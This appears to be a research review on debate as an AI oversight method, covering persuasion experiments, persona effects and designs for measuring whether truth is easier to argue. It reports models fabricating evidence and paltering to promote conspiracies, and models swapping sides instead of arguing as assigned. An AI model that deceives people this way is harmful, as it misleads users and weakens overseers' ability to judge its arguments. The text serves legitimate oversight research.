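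Inaccurate claims may have hurt the advocates so little because nobody corrected them, as an opponent in a debate could. A pro-Trump debater whose opening statement scored 53 for accuracy would give its opponent much more to attack than a pro-Harris debater whose opening scored 88. This accuracy gap could then lead to a gap in win rates, although debaters facing an opponent might also make safer claims from the start.

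Researchers could test this by having two copies of a model argue for opposing candidates, with rebuttals in some debates and only opening statements in others. If the less accurate side did worse only when its opponent could reply, that would suggest one-sided persuasion studies underestimate the persuasiveness gap in debates.

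## Is the truth easier for a model to argue than a falsehood?

The truth seems little easier to argue than a falsehood when a model is free to make things up and nobody argues back. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o was about as good at talking people into conspiracy theories as out of them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for true answers, but only among people who were already confident.

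Debate works only if the truth has an advantage. If both answers are equally easy to argue, a verdict between equally skilled debaters reflects little more than luck and the judge's bias, and training on such verdicts gives the debaters no incentive to be honest. Buhl and colleagues make this a formal requirement of their safety case: when both debaters play their best strategies, no dishonest answer may earn a higher reward than an honest one.

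Both sets of experiments test persuasion. The listener could reply to the persuader, but there was no second debater.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that everyone's rating had room to rise or fall. A model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, with the side chosen at random. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

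An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The same tool scored the models' claims from 0 to 100, and claims below 40 appear as false in the table.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
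| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

With safeguards removed, GPT-4o was slightly more persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval includes a truth advantage of about one point at most. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards changed little, since standard GPT-4o still tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. The three newer models in the table differed in which side they argued better.

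GPT-4o made less accurate claims when it argued for a conspiracy than when it argued against one. The average accuracy scores were 67.5 and 87.0 for the standard model, and 65.0 and 77.2 with safeguards removed. So the less accurate side persuaded people about as well as the other, much as in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for conspiracies as slightly stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84, and said they contained more new information.

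People were more likely to change their minds by a very large amount when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The fourth experiment, with newer models, showed the same pattern.

How much this would help in a debate depends on the judge's starting view. An undecided judge needs only a small shift to pick either answer, and the false side was at least as good at producing small shifts. A judge who firmly believes the wrong answer needs a large shift, which arguing for the truth produced more often. But Costello and colleagues excluded firm believers and firm sceptics, so this last point is a guess about people they did not test.

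People were also more cautious about repeating conspiracy theories than about believing them. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share willing to publish a post supporting a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the model argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points when Claude or Grok argued for it. This difference appeared even among people whose beliefs had not moved in the model's direction, so it probably reflects what people are willing to say in public more than how well the models argued.

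### A rule of accuracy

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell by about three fifths, to 4.6 points. Its effect when debunking them was 11.0 points, not significantly different from the standard model's 12.9.

The rule hurt the false side much more because that side had been breaking it much more often. The share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% when the model argued for a conspiracy, but only from 4.5% to 4.0% when it argued against one.

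Persuasion also seems to depend mostly on facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes of the debunking effect one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect survived when they halved the length of the AI's replies, told people that the AI wanted to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or replaced it with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. If persuasion depends on facts, a rule that allows only true claims will hurt the side with fewer facts to cite.

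Part of the drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the conspiracy, which happened 14.8% of the time under the accuracy rule. It often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the conspiracy, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to this kind of non-compliance.

The figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much as refusals. When the model did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was roughly 7.6 points, about 64% of the standard model's 11.9. That drop is more than half of the total fall to 4.6. In conversations where the model had agreed, or would have agreed, to promote the theory, debunking was still 3.1 points more effective, although this result only just reached significance (p = .045).

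A model can still mislead people without saying anything false, which is called paltering. It can pick out suggestive facts, leave out context, or place two true statements side by side so that they imply a third claim. Even in the quarter of rule-bound conversations with the highest accuracy scores, arguing for the conspiracy raised belief in it by 5.1 points.

The accuracy rule can contribute to either a truth advantage or a position-linked skill gap, depending on whether the model is right about which facts are true. If it is right, the rule makes the outcome depend more on the strength of each case, which is what a debate is supposed to measure. If it classifies true facts as false, the rule makes it withhold them. This creates a position-linked gap because the model argues the correct side less well than the evidence would allow.

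### Refusal and concession

Costello and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, permission to invent evidence, but when they told it to promote a conspiracy, it tried to in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the conspiracy in 62.5% and declined outright in 15.6%. Across all these conversations, belief in the conspiracy fell by an average of 14.0 points. Claude, Grok and Gemini followed the same instructions in 97%, 94% and 88% of conversations. All four models have newer successors, so the exact rates are dated, but they show that models can differ greatly in what they are willing to argue.

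Small open models can also refuse to argue a position, which is the extreme case of a skill gap between positions. *InspireDebate* reports that Qwen-1.5B, like the Llama model mentioned earlier, often refused to argue about sensitive topics.

A debater that switches sides, as GPT-5.2 mostly did, creates a more confusing transcript than one that refuses outright. The judge reads two speakers supporting the same answer and may mistake one model repeating its own view for agreement between independent parties. The debate has become a consultancy in which the model picks the answer, and no opponent objects if that answer is wrong.

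Jones and colleagues recorded a milder version, in which a model starts to argue its assigned answer and then gives up. Their models conceded in 8.0% of conversations when assigned a false answer, but in only 1 of 1,467 conversations when assigned a true one. Concessions were also more common when the listener disagreed at the start, a situation debaters constantly face.

Some false answers were especially hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models assigned to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. This question accounted for almost half of all concessions. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, but Jones and colleagues had by then dropped the questions that caused the most trouble. On the questions they kept, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of conversations where it argued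 for a falsehood, so GPT-5 was probably more persistent.

### When the model is wrong about the facts

An accuracy rule and a tendency to refuse falsehoods favour the true side only if the model can recognise which side is true. Suppose the food additive is harmful, but the model believes it is safe. Under an accuracy rule, the debater for "harmful" leaves out a sound study because it believes other scientists have discredited it. The rule doesn't stop the debater for "safe" from repeating mistaken claims, because it believes them. A model that refuses to spread misinformation might refuse to argue "harmful" at all. The judge would be more likely to find the right answer if the developer had imposed neither restriction.

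The conspiracy experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem, because nearly all the theories were false and the model had presumably learned this. One exception may be the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, one of the recurring topics. On a disputed question like this, an accuracy rule permits different arguments depending on which account the model has learned to treat as accurate.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots are good at recognising widespread falsehoods. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. But a chatbot that rejected every unusual claim would also have passed. The testers would have needed to include true claims that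 sound like propaganda to learn how often restrictions on spreading falsehoods would also stop a chatbot from arguing for the truth.

### Reasoning questions with known answers

Jones and colleagues avoided disputed facts by using 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question is whether a billiard ball is smoother than an exact scale model of the Earth of the same size. The questions are tricky enough that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right.

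Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who had instructions to argue for a particular answer, and they answered again after each conversation. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps being wrong. An adviser arguing for a falsehood therefore often had a bad record too, which makes some comparisons between true and false answers unreliable. The most reliable comparisons use each person's first conversation, before the adviser had any record, and the last conversation in the experiments that varied the truth of the adviser's final answer independently of its record. The figures below count only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the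 person's initial answer.

In the first two experiments, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence, just over 20% on average. GPT-4.5 had no advantage there when it argued for the correct answer. In the first experiment, it won people over 76% of the time with the correct answer and 82% with the wrong one. But in the first conversation, which was about a question on which people felt confident, it succeeded 84% of the time with the correct answer and 57% with the wrong one across the two experiments.

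Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations with models from all four experiments. Their exploratory analysis implies a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

Nearly all of this advantage came from people who had been right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's chance of talking them out of the correct answer fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who had been wrong, its chance of success fell only from 83% to 77%.

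So confidence alone gave people little protection. It wasn't a good sign of being right either, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The most likely explanation is that many of the people who were confidently right knew something relevant and could use it to find the flaw in a false argument.

The third experiment fits this explanation. Some participants had no conversation and only saw a message naming the supposed correct answer. Without feedback on their answers, they followed true hints 25% of the time and false ones 32%. Participants who had conversations followed true advice 81% of the time and false advice 48%, although the adviser's record could have contributed to that gap in later rounds. True answers seem to have an advantage only when there is an exchange of arguments.

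Raw success rates can make the truth advantage look much larger than it is. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. People gave the right answer 82% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45% of the time when Claude argued for that. But people who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a falsehood. These shifts are almost equal on the log-odds scale (about 0.69 and 0.65). DeepSeek v3 changed accuracy more when it argued for falsehoods (down 17.5 points) than when it argued for the truth (up 8.3 points).

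In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues tested people on questions they were roughly 90% confident about. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, a significant difference. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that was not quite significant (p = .060).

These results do not establish that the truth helps human advisers more than it helps models. The two advantages did not differ significantly (p = .27), and with only 140 final conversations with GPT-5, a real advantage of 15 points could easily go undetected. The 63% figure is more worrying, because it means GPT-5 usually talked people out of correct answers they had held with high confidence.

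### Truth, or what the model already thinks?

Even where models did better with the truth, the reason may have been that they are more persuasive when they argue for positions they are "biased toward". Jones and colleagues point out that the correct answers in their experiments were also the ones the models would have given if asked neutrally. If this bias explains the result, the truth would have little advantage on questions the model gets wrong, whether because its training data could not teach it the answer or because its developer had pushed it toward a different one.

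This would fit the 2025 debates in which Carro and colleagues found that models did better when arguing for their prior beliefs. Those debates were on questions with no correct answers. Jones and colleagues used questions that had correct answers, but could not separate those answers from the model's beliefs. The concessions fit this explanation too, since they happened almost entirely on the false side. Removing them from the pooled data left a smaller truth advantage that was no longer quite significant (p = .053). However, the advantage was still linked to the listener's confidence, so models giving up cannot be the whole explanation.

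Human advisers do not always know the right answer, so their results can separate the effect of an answer being true from the effect of the adviser believing it. In their last conversations, they succeeded about as often when arguing for their original answer (50%) as when arguing against it (48%). They did worst when arguing for falsehoods on questions they had originally answered correctly (26%), compared with 43% for falsehoods they had believed. But they did very well when arguing for the correct answer to questions they had originally got wrong (74%). Advisers therefore did not need to believe an answer to argue it well, at least when it was correct.

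Nobody has shown the same for models. A direct test would have a model argue for both the correct and incorrect answers to questions it consistently gets wrong. If people still found the correct answer more convincing, the advantage would come from the answer being true and not just from the model believing it.

### What an opponent could change

In all of these experiments, only the listener could object to a false argument. Listeners who were confidently right often could, but unsure listeners could not. In a debate, the opponent can raise objections that an unsure judge would not think of.

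If debate works that way, it should help unsure judges at least as much as confident ones, and there is weak evidence that it does. In the 2026 experiment where debate improved human accuracy and consultancy did not, Carro and colleagues found that judges with lower initial confidence gained about 4 percentage points more than the others. The difference was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what Jones and colleagues found with a single adviser.

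The closest thing to a rebuttal in the conspiracy experiments was a corrective conversation. After a model had promoted a conspiracy, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o read the exchange and correct its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and the debunking effect persisted. The second conversation therefore reversed the effect of the false case but not the true one, which is roughly what debate's central claim predicts.

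But the correction had advantages that no debater would have. Participants first read a notice that the AI might have given them false information. The correcting model could see the first model's instructions, and the first model could not reply. Also, no one told the correcting model to attack an honest case dishonestly. In a debate, the debater for the false answer could do that, for example by inventing a flaw in a sound study of the food additive.

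An opponent may be most useful against paltering, because it can supply the missing context even when every claim would pass a fact-check. But the opponent must be able and willing to argue the correct side, and using two copies of one model does not guarantee that. More argument does not always favour the truth either. In the panels of identical AI judges, outnumbered members held out longer when their view was wrong than when it was right.

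## Does an assigned persona change how well a model argues?

An assigned persona changes a model's style of argument and how readily it gives in. It is much less clear whether it makes the model better at persuading a judge, because the largest study of personas in debate did not use a judge.

A persona is an identity or character that an experimenter describes in a model's instructions, such as a retired teacher from Brazil with conservative views. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies in which several models discuss a question, often to agree on an answer. It divides personas into background (who the agent is and what it knows), personality (how it argues) and stance (the position it must defend). Debaters in oversight experiments always have a stance but often have no assigned background or personality.

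In about 54% of the 151 set-ups in the review, at least two participants had different personas. Researchers mostly do this to bring in different viewpoints and keep the agents from all making the same mistake. They have rarely tested which personas improve a debate.

Personas could matter for oversight in two ways. Two copies of a model may no longer be equally matched if they have different personas, even though they share weights. A persona might also shrink the gap between how well a model argues for one position and how well it argues for another. For example, a model that hedges when it argues that the food additive is harmful might hedge less when playing a toxicologist who works for a consumer group.

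### Five hundred personas and 131 dilemmas

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) took 131 relationship disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose disputes that had split human raters evenly between blaming the poster and blaming the other people involved. They drew 500 personas at random from 10,800 combinations of age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality.

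GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B played these personas. Each persona first rated who was to blame, from 1 (the author) to 5 (the others). For each dilemma, the researchers picked ten pairs of personas that disagreed and had them argue for up to five turns. The personas gave a new rating after every turn, and the debate stopped early if they converged.

Liu and colleagues used three measures:

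- the consensus rate, which is the share of debates that end with both agents giving the same answer
- the self-alignment rate, which is how often an agent's final answer matches its own first answer (an earlier version of the paper calls this the win rate)
- efficiency, which is the average number of turns needed to reach agreement

Political ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas reached agreement most often and in fewer turns, while authoritarian personas on the left and right took longer and agreed less often. Disagreeable personas struggled to reach agreement, and open or conscientious ones did better. Social class showed no clear trend, and the effect of gender differed between models.

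### Why reaching agreement is not winning

These measures conflate how well an agent argues with how easily it gives in. Suppose two personas argue equally well, each persuading its opponent 30% of the time, but an agreeable persona gives in 60% of the time and a stubborn one 20%. If the two sides give in independently and a debate ends in agreement whenever at least one does, the agreeable persona reaches agreement in 72% of debates and the stubborn one in 44%. But the stubborn persona keeps its first answer 80% of the time and the agreeable one only 40%. The two measures therefore rank the personas in opposite orders, although a judge comparing their arguments would have no reason to prefer either.

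A persona with both a high consensus rate and a high win rate would be better evidence of skill, because giving in raises the consensus rate but lowers the win rate. Liu and colleagues reported this result for libertarian-left personas in the earlier version of their paper, but in the revised version they write that personas with higher consensus rates "tend to be more easily persuaded". In their November 2025 abstract, they report higher consensus for liberal and open personas, but no longer report higher win rates. A willingness to yield probably explains much of these personas' apparent success.

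The instructions encouraged agents to yield, telling them that they could keep or change their answer and that "intellectual honesty matters more than consistency". In their 2026 oversight experiment, Carro and colleagues instead forbade debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. Under that rule, a debater with an agreeable persona cannot end the debate by agreeing and can succeed only by convincing the judge.

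Stubbornness may be an advantage when there is no judge. Motger and colleagues cite an experiment in which stubborn agents had more influence on the group's final answer. Researchers can request this trait with a single sentence in the instructions. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compares agents told to revise their views readily with agents told to keep them unless the evidence against them is overwhelming.

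Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, also warn that consensus can come from flattery, imitation or one agent dominating the others. They propose counting how often other agents move towards an agent's previous position, and giving more weight to moves backed by good reasoning. This shows which agents the others moved towards, but an agent whose opponents are easily swayed would still look influential.

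Liu and colleagues found better evidence that personas affect the arguments themselves in a separate analysis, where an AI rater scored each turn for appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. Libertarian-left personas, which agreed most often, started with a higher average for emotion than authoritarian-right ones (3.22 against 2.84) and scored slightly lower for logic (3.32 against 3.42). Disagreeable personas scored far lower than agreeable ones for credibility (1.95 against 2.93) but slightly higher for logic (3.43 against 3.30). The scores measure how much of each appeal a turn contained, not how good it was, and a different audience might respond to a different mix.

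Another possible explanation is that a model argues best as a persona close to its own views. Without a persona, GPT-4o gave an average blame rating of 2.86, higher than under any group of personas. A higher rating means less blame, and libertarian-left personas blamed the author least of the four ideologies, so they were the closest to GPT-4o's default. Llama 4 gave a lower average without a persona than with one, so its default was closer to the harsher authoritarian-right personas. If closeness to the default were the main cause, those personas should have done best in Llama 4, but Liu and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent across the two models. I would not rule the explanation out, though, because averages over so many dilemmas are a crude measure of closeness.

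### Do personas fade during a debate?

Models playing a persona often drift back towards their own views, which is a problem for any debater whose persona conflicts with those views. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) showed this with models that are now very old, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. The models played Republicans and Democrats, each with a generated life story, and a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". The agents discussed gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and repeatedly rated how serious each problem was from 0 to 10.

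The third agent, which represented the model's default view, hardly moved. The partisan agents moved towards it, mostly in the first round. The default was closer to the Democratic position on every topic except immigration, so the Republican agents moved a long way. The partisan agents still drifted when the researchers removed the default agent, and even when two Republican agents talked only to each other.

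To test whether the model's own views caused the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed those views by training Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers from a Republican persona, 20 for each of 100 political questions. This lowered the default agent's final rating of racism as a problem from 8.4 to between 1.9 and 5.1, depending on how many of the model's parameters they trained. When they reran the debates with the original life stories, the partisan agents shifted in the same direction as the default agent. This is strong evidence that the underlying model's views influence those its personas express.

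However, the ratings came from the agents themselves. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) instead used another model to score each statement. The study tested five newer models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, over ten rounds of debate. Republican agents again moved towards the Democratic position, while Democratic and neutral agents stayed near where they started. When the researchers announced that the debate was ending and asked for closing statements, the Republican agents moved even further from their opening positions.

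Unlike the earlier researchers, Bandaru and colleagues found that agents from the same party made each other more extreme on some topics. Their scorer was Mistral 7B, one of the models in which Taubenfeld and colleagues had found the drift, so its scores may have been biased.

Research from 2026 suggests that persona drift is still a problem, although little of it concerns debates before a judge. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models followed their instructions less closely as conversations grew longer, and eventually returned to their default way of responding. One proposed cause is that the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model attends to. One of these studies found significant drift within eight rounds, which is longer than most oversight debates. But Taubenfeld and colleagues saw the largest shift in the first round, so drift could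 still affect a three-round debate. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that telling agents to debate made their personas less stable.

Models can drift away from their default character as well as back to it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations and found that the models moved away from the usual assistant character in conversations about therapy or AI self-awareness, but stayed close to it in coding and writing. Some features of an assigned persona can also last. In *The Social Laboratory*, debating agents strongly tended towards consensus, but their personas still produced stable differences. For example, agents with an analyst persona reported more mental effort.

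Drift could be a problem for oversight if it affects the two debaters unequally. A persona that matches the model's views would stay close to them, while an opposing persona may soften with every round. The skill gap between the two positions would then grow during the debate. However, these experiments measured expressed opinions, which the agents were free to change. A debater that cannot concede might keep arguing just as well, or it might hold its position but argue less well.

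### Giving the persona to the judge

Experimenters can also give personas to judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran oversight debates in which two copies of GPT-4o argued about whether claims about COVID-19 were true. They first recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups of judges, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. Consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered the mainstream judges' from 63.4% to about 56%. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it about 60% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time, even though the mainstream judges' beliefs about the pandemic were generally accurate.

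Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o judges personas based on these participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| Humans | 70.1% |
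| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

The persona itself accounts for most of the improvement, since GPT-4o gained 7.5 points even when the debaters did not know about the persona. It is unclear why the persona helped. The persona judges did not imitate the people they were based on especially well. After debates, they agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for judges without personas. Given how accurate each group was, the persona judges and the humans would have agreed about 61% of the time if their mistakes had been unrelated.

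The result looks very different from the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which the assigned belief largely determined Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts. Those judges started with a view on the topic under debate. The COVID-19 personas had general opinions, which left the judge freer to decide whether, say, a cloth mask blocks fewer particles than a surgical one. A persona may therefore bias a judge heavily or hardly at all, depending on how directly it relates to the question.

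### When one side adapts better to the judge

Telling the debaters about the judge's persona raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Tailoring may hardly matter, or both debaters may have tailored their arguments equally well, so the effects cancelled out. There could also be a gap between positions that the average doesn't show.

Suppose a model is better at tailoring the case for "true" than the case for "false", and this raises the log-odds of a "true" verdict by 0.4. Accuracy would rise from 77.3% to about 84% on true claims and fall to about 70% on false ones. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would be about 77%, almost the same as without tailoring. Comparing accuracy on true and false claims, with and without knowledge of the persona, would reveal such a gap.

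The side that adapts better to the judge is not necessarily the correct one. A debater may know which evidence a vaccine-sceptic judge distrusts and frame its case around that, while its opponent, a copy of the same model, avoids appealing to sceptical views because of its training. If debaters can choose their positions, they may adapt by changing sides instead. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models often picked the position that suited the judge's persona.

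## How can a position-linked skill gap be detected?

The clearest way to detect a position-linked skill gap is to have two models with opposite beliefs argue both sides of the same question, against the same opponent and before the same judge. If the judge favours one side, both models benefit when they argue it, so a difference between them on the same position should come from the models. Swapping sides alone takes less work and is far more common, but it cannot detect this kind of gap.

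### What a side swap leaves in

Suppose model A beats model B in 80% of debates when A argues that the food additive is safe, and B beats A in 60% when B argues that it is safe. A wins 80% on one side and 40% on the other, an average of 60%, so A is the better debater. Averaged over the two models, the "safe" side wins 70%.

The swap separates A's general ability from the advantage of arguing "safe", but it doesn't show what causes that advantage. The evidence may favour "safe", the judge may be biased towards it, or both models may argue "harmful" badly. The swap is even less informative with two copies of one model, because each copy argues "harmful" as weakly as the other.

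In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions, rotating the models through both sides. They had adapted the motions from a school debating championship and rewritten them to give each side a fair burden of proof, but the side opposing the motion still won about 70% of the time.

Neither debater saw the other's speech for the current round, so the opposition did not get to answer the proposition's final speech, though the AI judges may still have read one side's speeches first. Models may be better at attacking a policy than at defending one, the judges may prefer the status quo, or the six motions may have been harder to defend than they looked. Rotating the models does not distinguish between these explanations, because every model faced the same difficulty when it drew the proposition.

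### A crossed design

Now suppose that model M believes the additive is safe and model N believes it is harmful. Each argues both positions against a third model, T, and the same judge decides every debate. The win rates here are invented:

| Debater | Wins arguing "safe" | Wins arguing "harmful" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, which believes "safe" | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| N, which believes "harmful" | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

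M wins 35 points more often with "safe" than with "harmful". N also wins more often with "safe", by 15 points, although it believes "harmful". Much of M's gap must therefore come from something both models face, such as better evidence for "safe" or a judge who already agrees with it. On each position, the model that believes it wins 10 points more often than the model that doesn't, so about 10 of M's 35 points seem to come from M itself and the other 25 from the position. An experimenter who tested only M might conclude from the 35-point gap that M argues "harmful" very badly.

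The experimenter needs both comparisons. If N were a better debater overall and won 5 points more on each side, M's lead on "safe" would shrink to 5 points and N's lead on "harmful" would grow to 15, but the average would still be 10.

The figure of 10 also holds only if M and N are equally affected by their beliefs. The table shows only that M's gap is 20 points larger than N's. If N argues both sides equally well, M's beliefs account for all 20 points, and the position accounts for just 15.

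A weakness that M and N share would not show up. For example, both developers might have trained their models to avoid alarming people about food, so that even N hedges when it argues "harmful". The experimenter would count this hedging as part of the position's disadvantage. Adding a debater without that training, such as a human expert, could reveal the shared weakness.

Leaving out T and having M debate N would not work, because belief would give neither debater an advantage over the other, however large its effect. Both argue for what they believe when M argues "safe" and N argues "harmful", and both argue against it after a swap.

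The hard part is finding M and N. The four models that Carro and colleagues tested in 2025 probably agreed on most questions. On some topics, though, models do have opposite leanings. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers.

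A forced choice between candidates is different from a belief about immigration or taxes, though, and an earlier Grok model gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones in *The Washington Post*'s test. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an audit of about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models were usually near the political centre. Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender, so those would be sensible topics to test first.

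Models from different companies also differ in much more than their beliefs. A cleaner option is to train two copies of one model on opposing documents, as Zahraei and colleagues did with their invented Dr. Anvik. M and N would then have nearly the same knowledge and debating style. But beliefs from brief extra training may not affect a model's arguments in the same way as beliefs from its original training.

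### The same design as a formula

The earlier log-odds formula can describe this design if it has a separate term for belief:

log-odds that a debater wins = its skill − opponent's skill + position + order + belief match

The position term is positive for a debater arguing "safe" and negative, by the same amount, for one arguing "harmful". Belief match adds a fixed amount, b, if the debater believes its assigned position, and subtracts b if the opponent believes its own. The order term drops out if the debaters speak simultaneously or take turns going first.

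Fitting the four invented win rates gives a position term of 0.52 and a belief match of 0.43 (about 75 Elo points). M and N have almost equal skill in this fit. The position term still combines the strength of the case, the judge's lean and any weakness that M and N share.

The position term can also include the effect of T's own beliefs. If T believes "safe" and belief affects it as much as it affects the other debaters, about 0.2 of the 0.52 comes from T arguing "harmful" less well than "safe". This does not distort the comparison between M and N, because both face the same T. But an experimenter should measure T's beliefs before attributing the position term to the question or the judge.

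The formula fits the table perfectly only because it has as many adjustable numbers as the table has win rates. Testing whether the effects add up in this way would require more questions and more debaters. Additivity is most likely to fail when win rates are near 0% or 100%. For example, a judge who votes "safe" in every debate would give M and N identical results, however differently they argued. Questions on which all four win rates fall between about 20% and 80% are much more informative.

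### How many debates it takes

Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 50% one takes about 194 debates. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't.

The crossed comparison needs more debates because it combines four uncertain win rates. In the invented example, meeting the same standards takes about 182 debates in each of the four cells, or roughly 730 in total. If the effect of belief were 5 points instead of 10, the total would be about 2,900.

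The formula suggests a version that needs fewer debates, in which M debates a copy of itself and N debates a copy of itself. The full belief effect raises the win rate for "safe" in M's debates and lowers it in N's. If the position term stayed at 0.52, "safe" would win about 72% of M's debates and 52% of N's. Telling those two rates apart takes only about 180 debates in total.

Self-play can't show whether M argues "safe" unusually well or "harmful" unusually badly. It also relies on the case for "safe" helping both models equally. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters had a larger lead when arguing the correct answer, so if M is stronger than N and the additive is safe, that larger lead could be mistaken for an effect of belief.

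All of these figures assume independent debates, but repeated debates on the same question are correlated. In the 2025 experiment, the judge usually picked the same position each time a question came up. Suppose verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.3 and an experimenter runs ten debates on each question. Then 194 debates would estimate a single win rate only about as precisely as 52 independent ones. Giving M and N the same questions removes some of this noise from the comparison between them, but the effect of belief may still vary between questions. Adding questions is usually better than repeating debates.

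All of this is feasible with AI debaters and an AI judge. In 2025, Carro and colleagues ran 1,740 debates in each format. With human judges, a study that collected several hundred verdicts on one pair of models would be large.

### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that compares arguing for the truth with arguing for a falsehood directly. They run an oversight method twice on each question. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and in the other it argues for the false one. The judge reports a probability each time, and the agent score difference, or ASD, is

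ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after the model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A positive ASD means that the model scores higher when it argues for the true answer.

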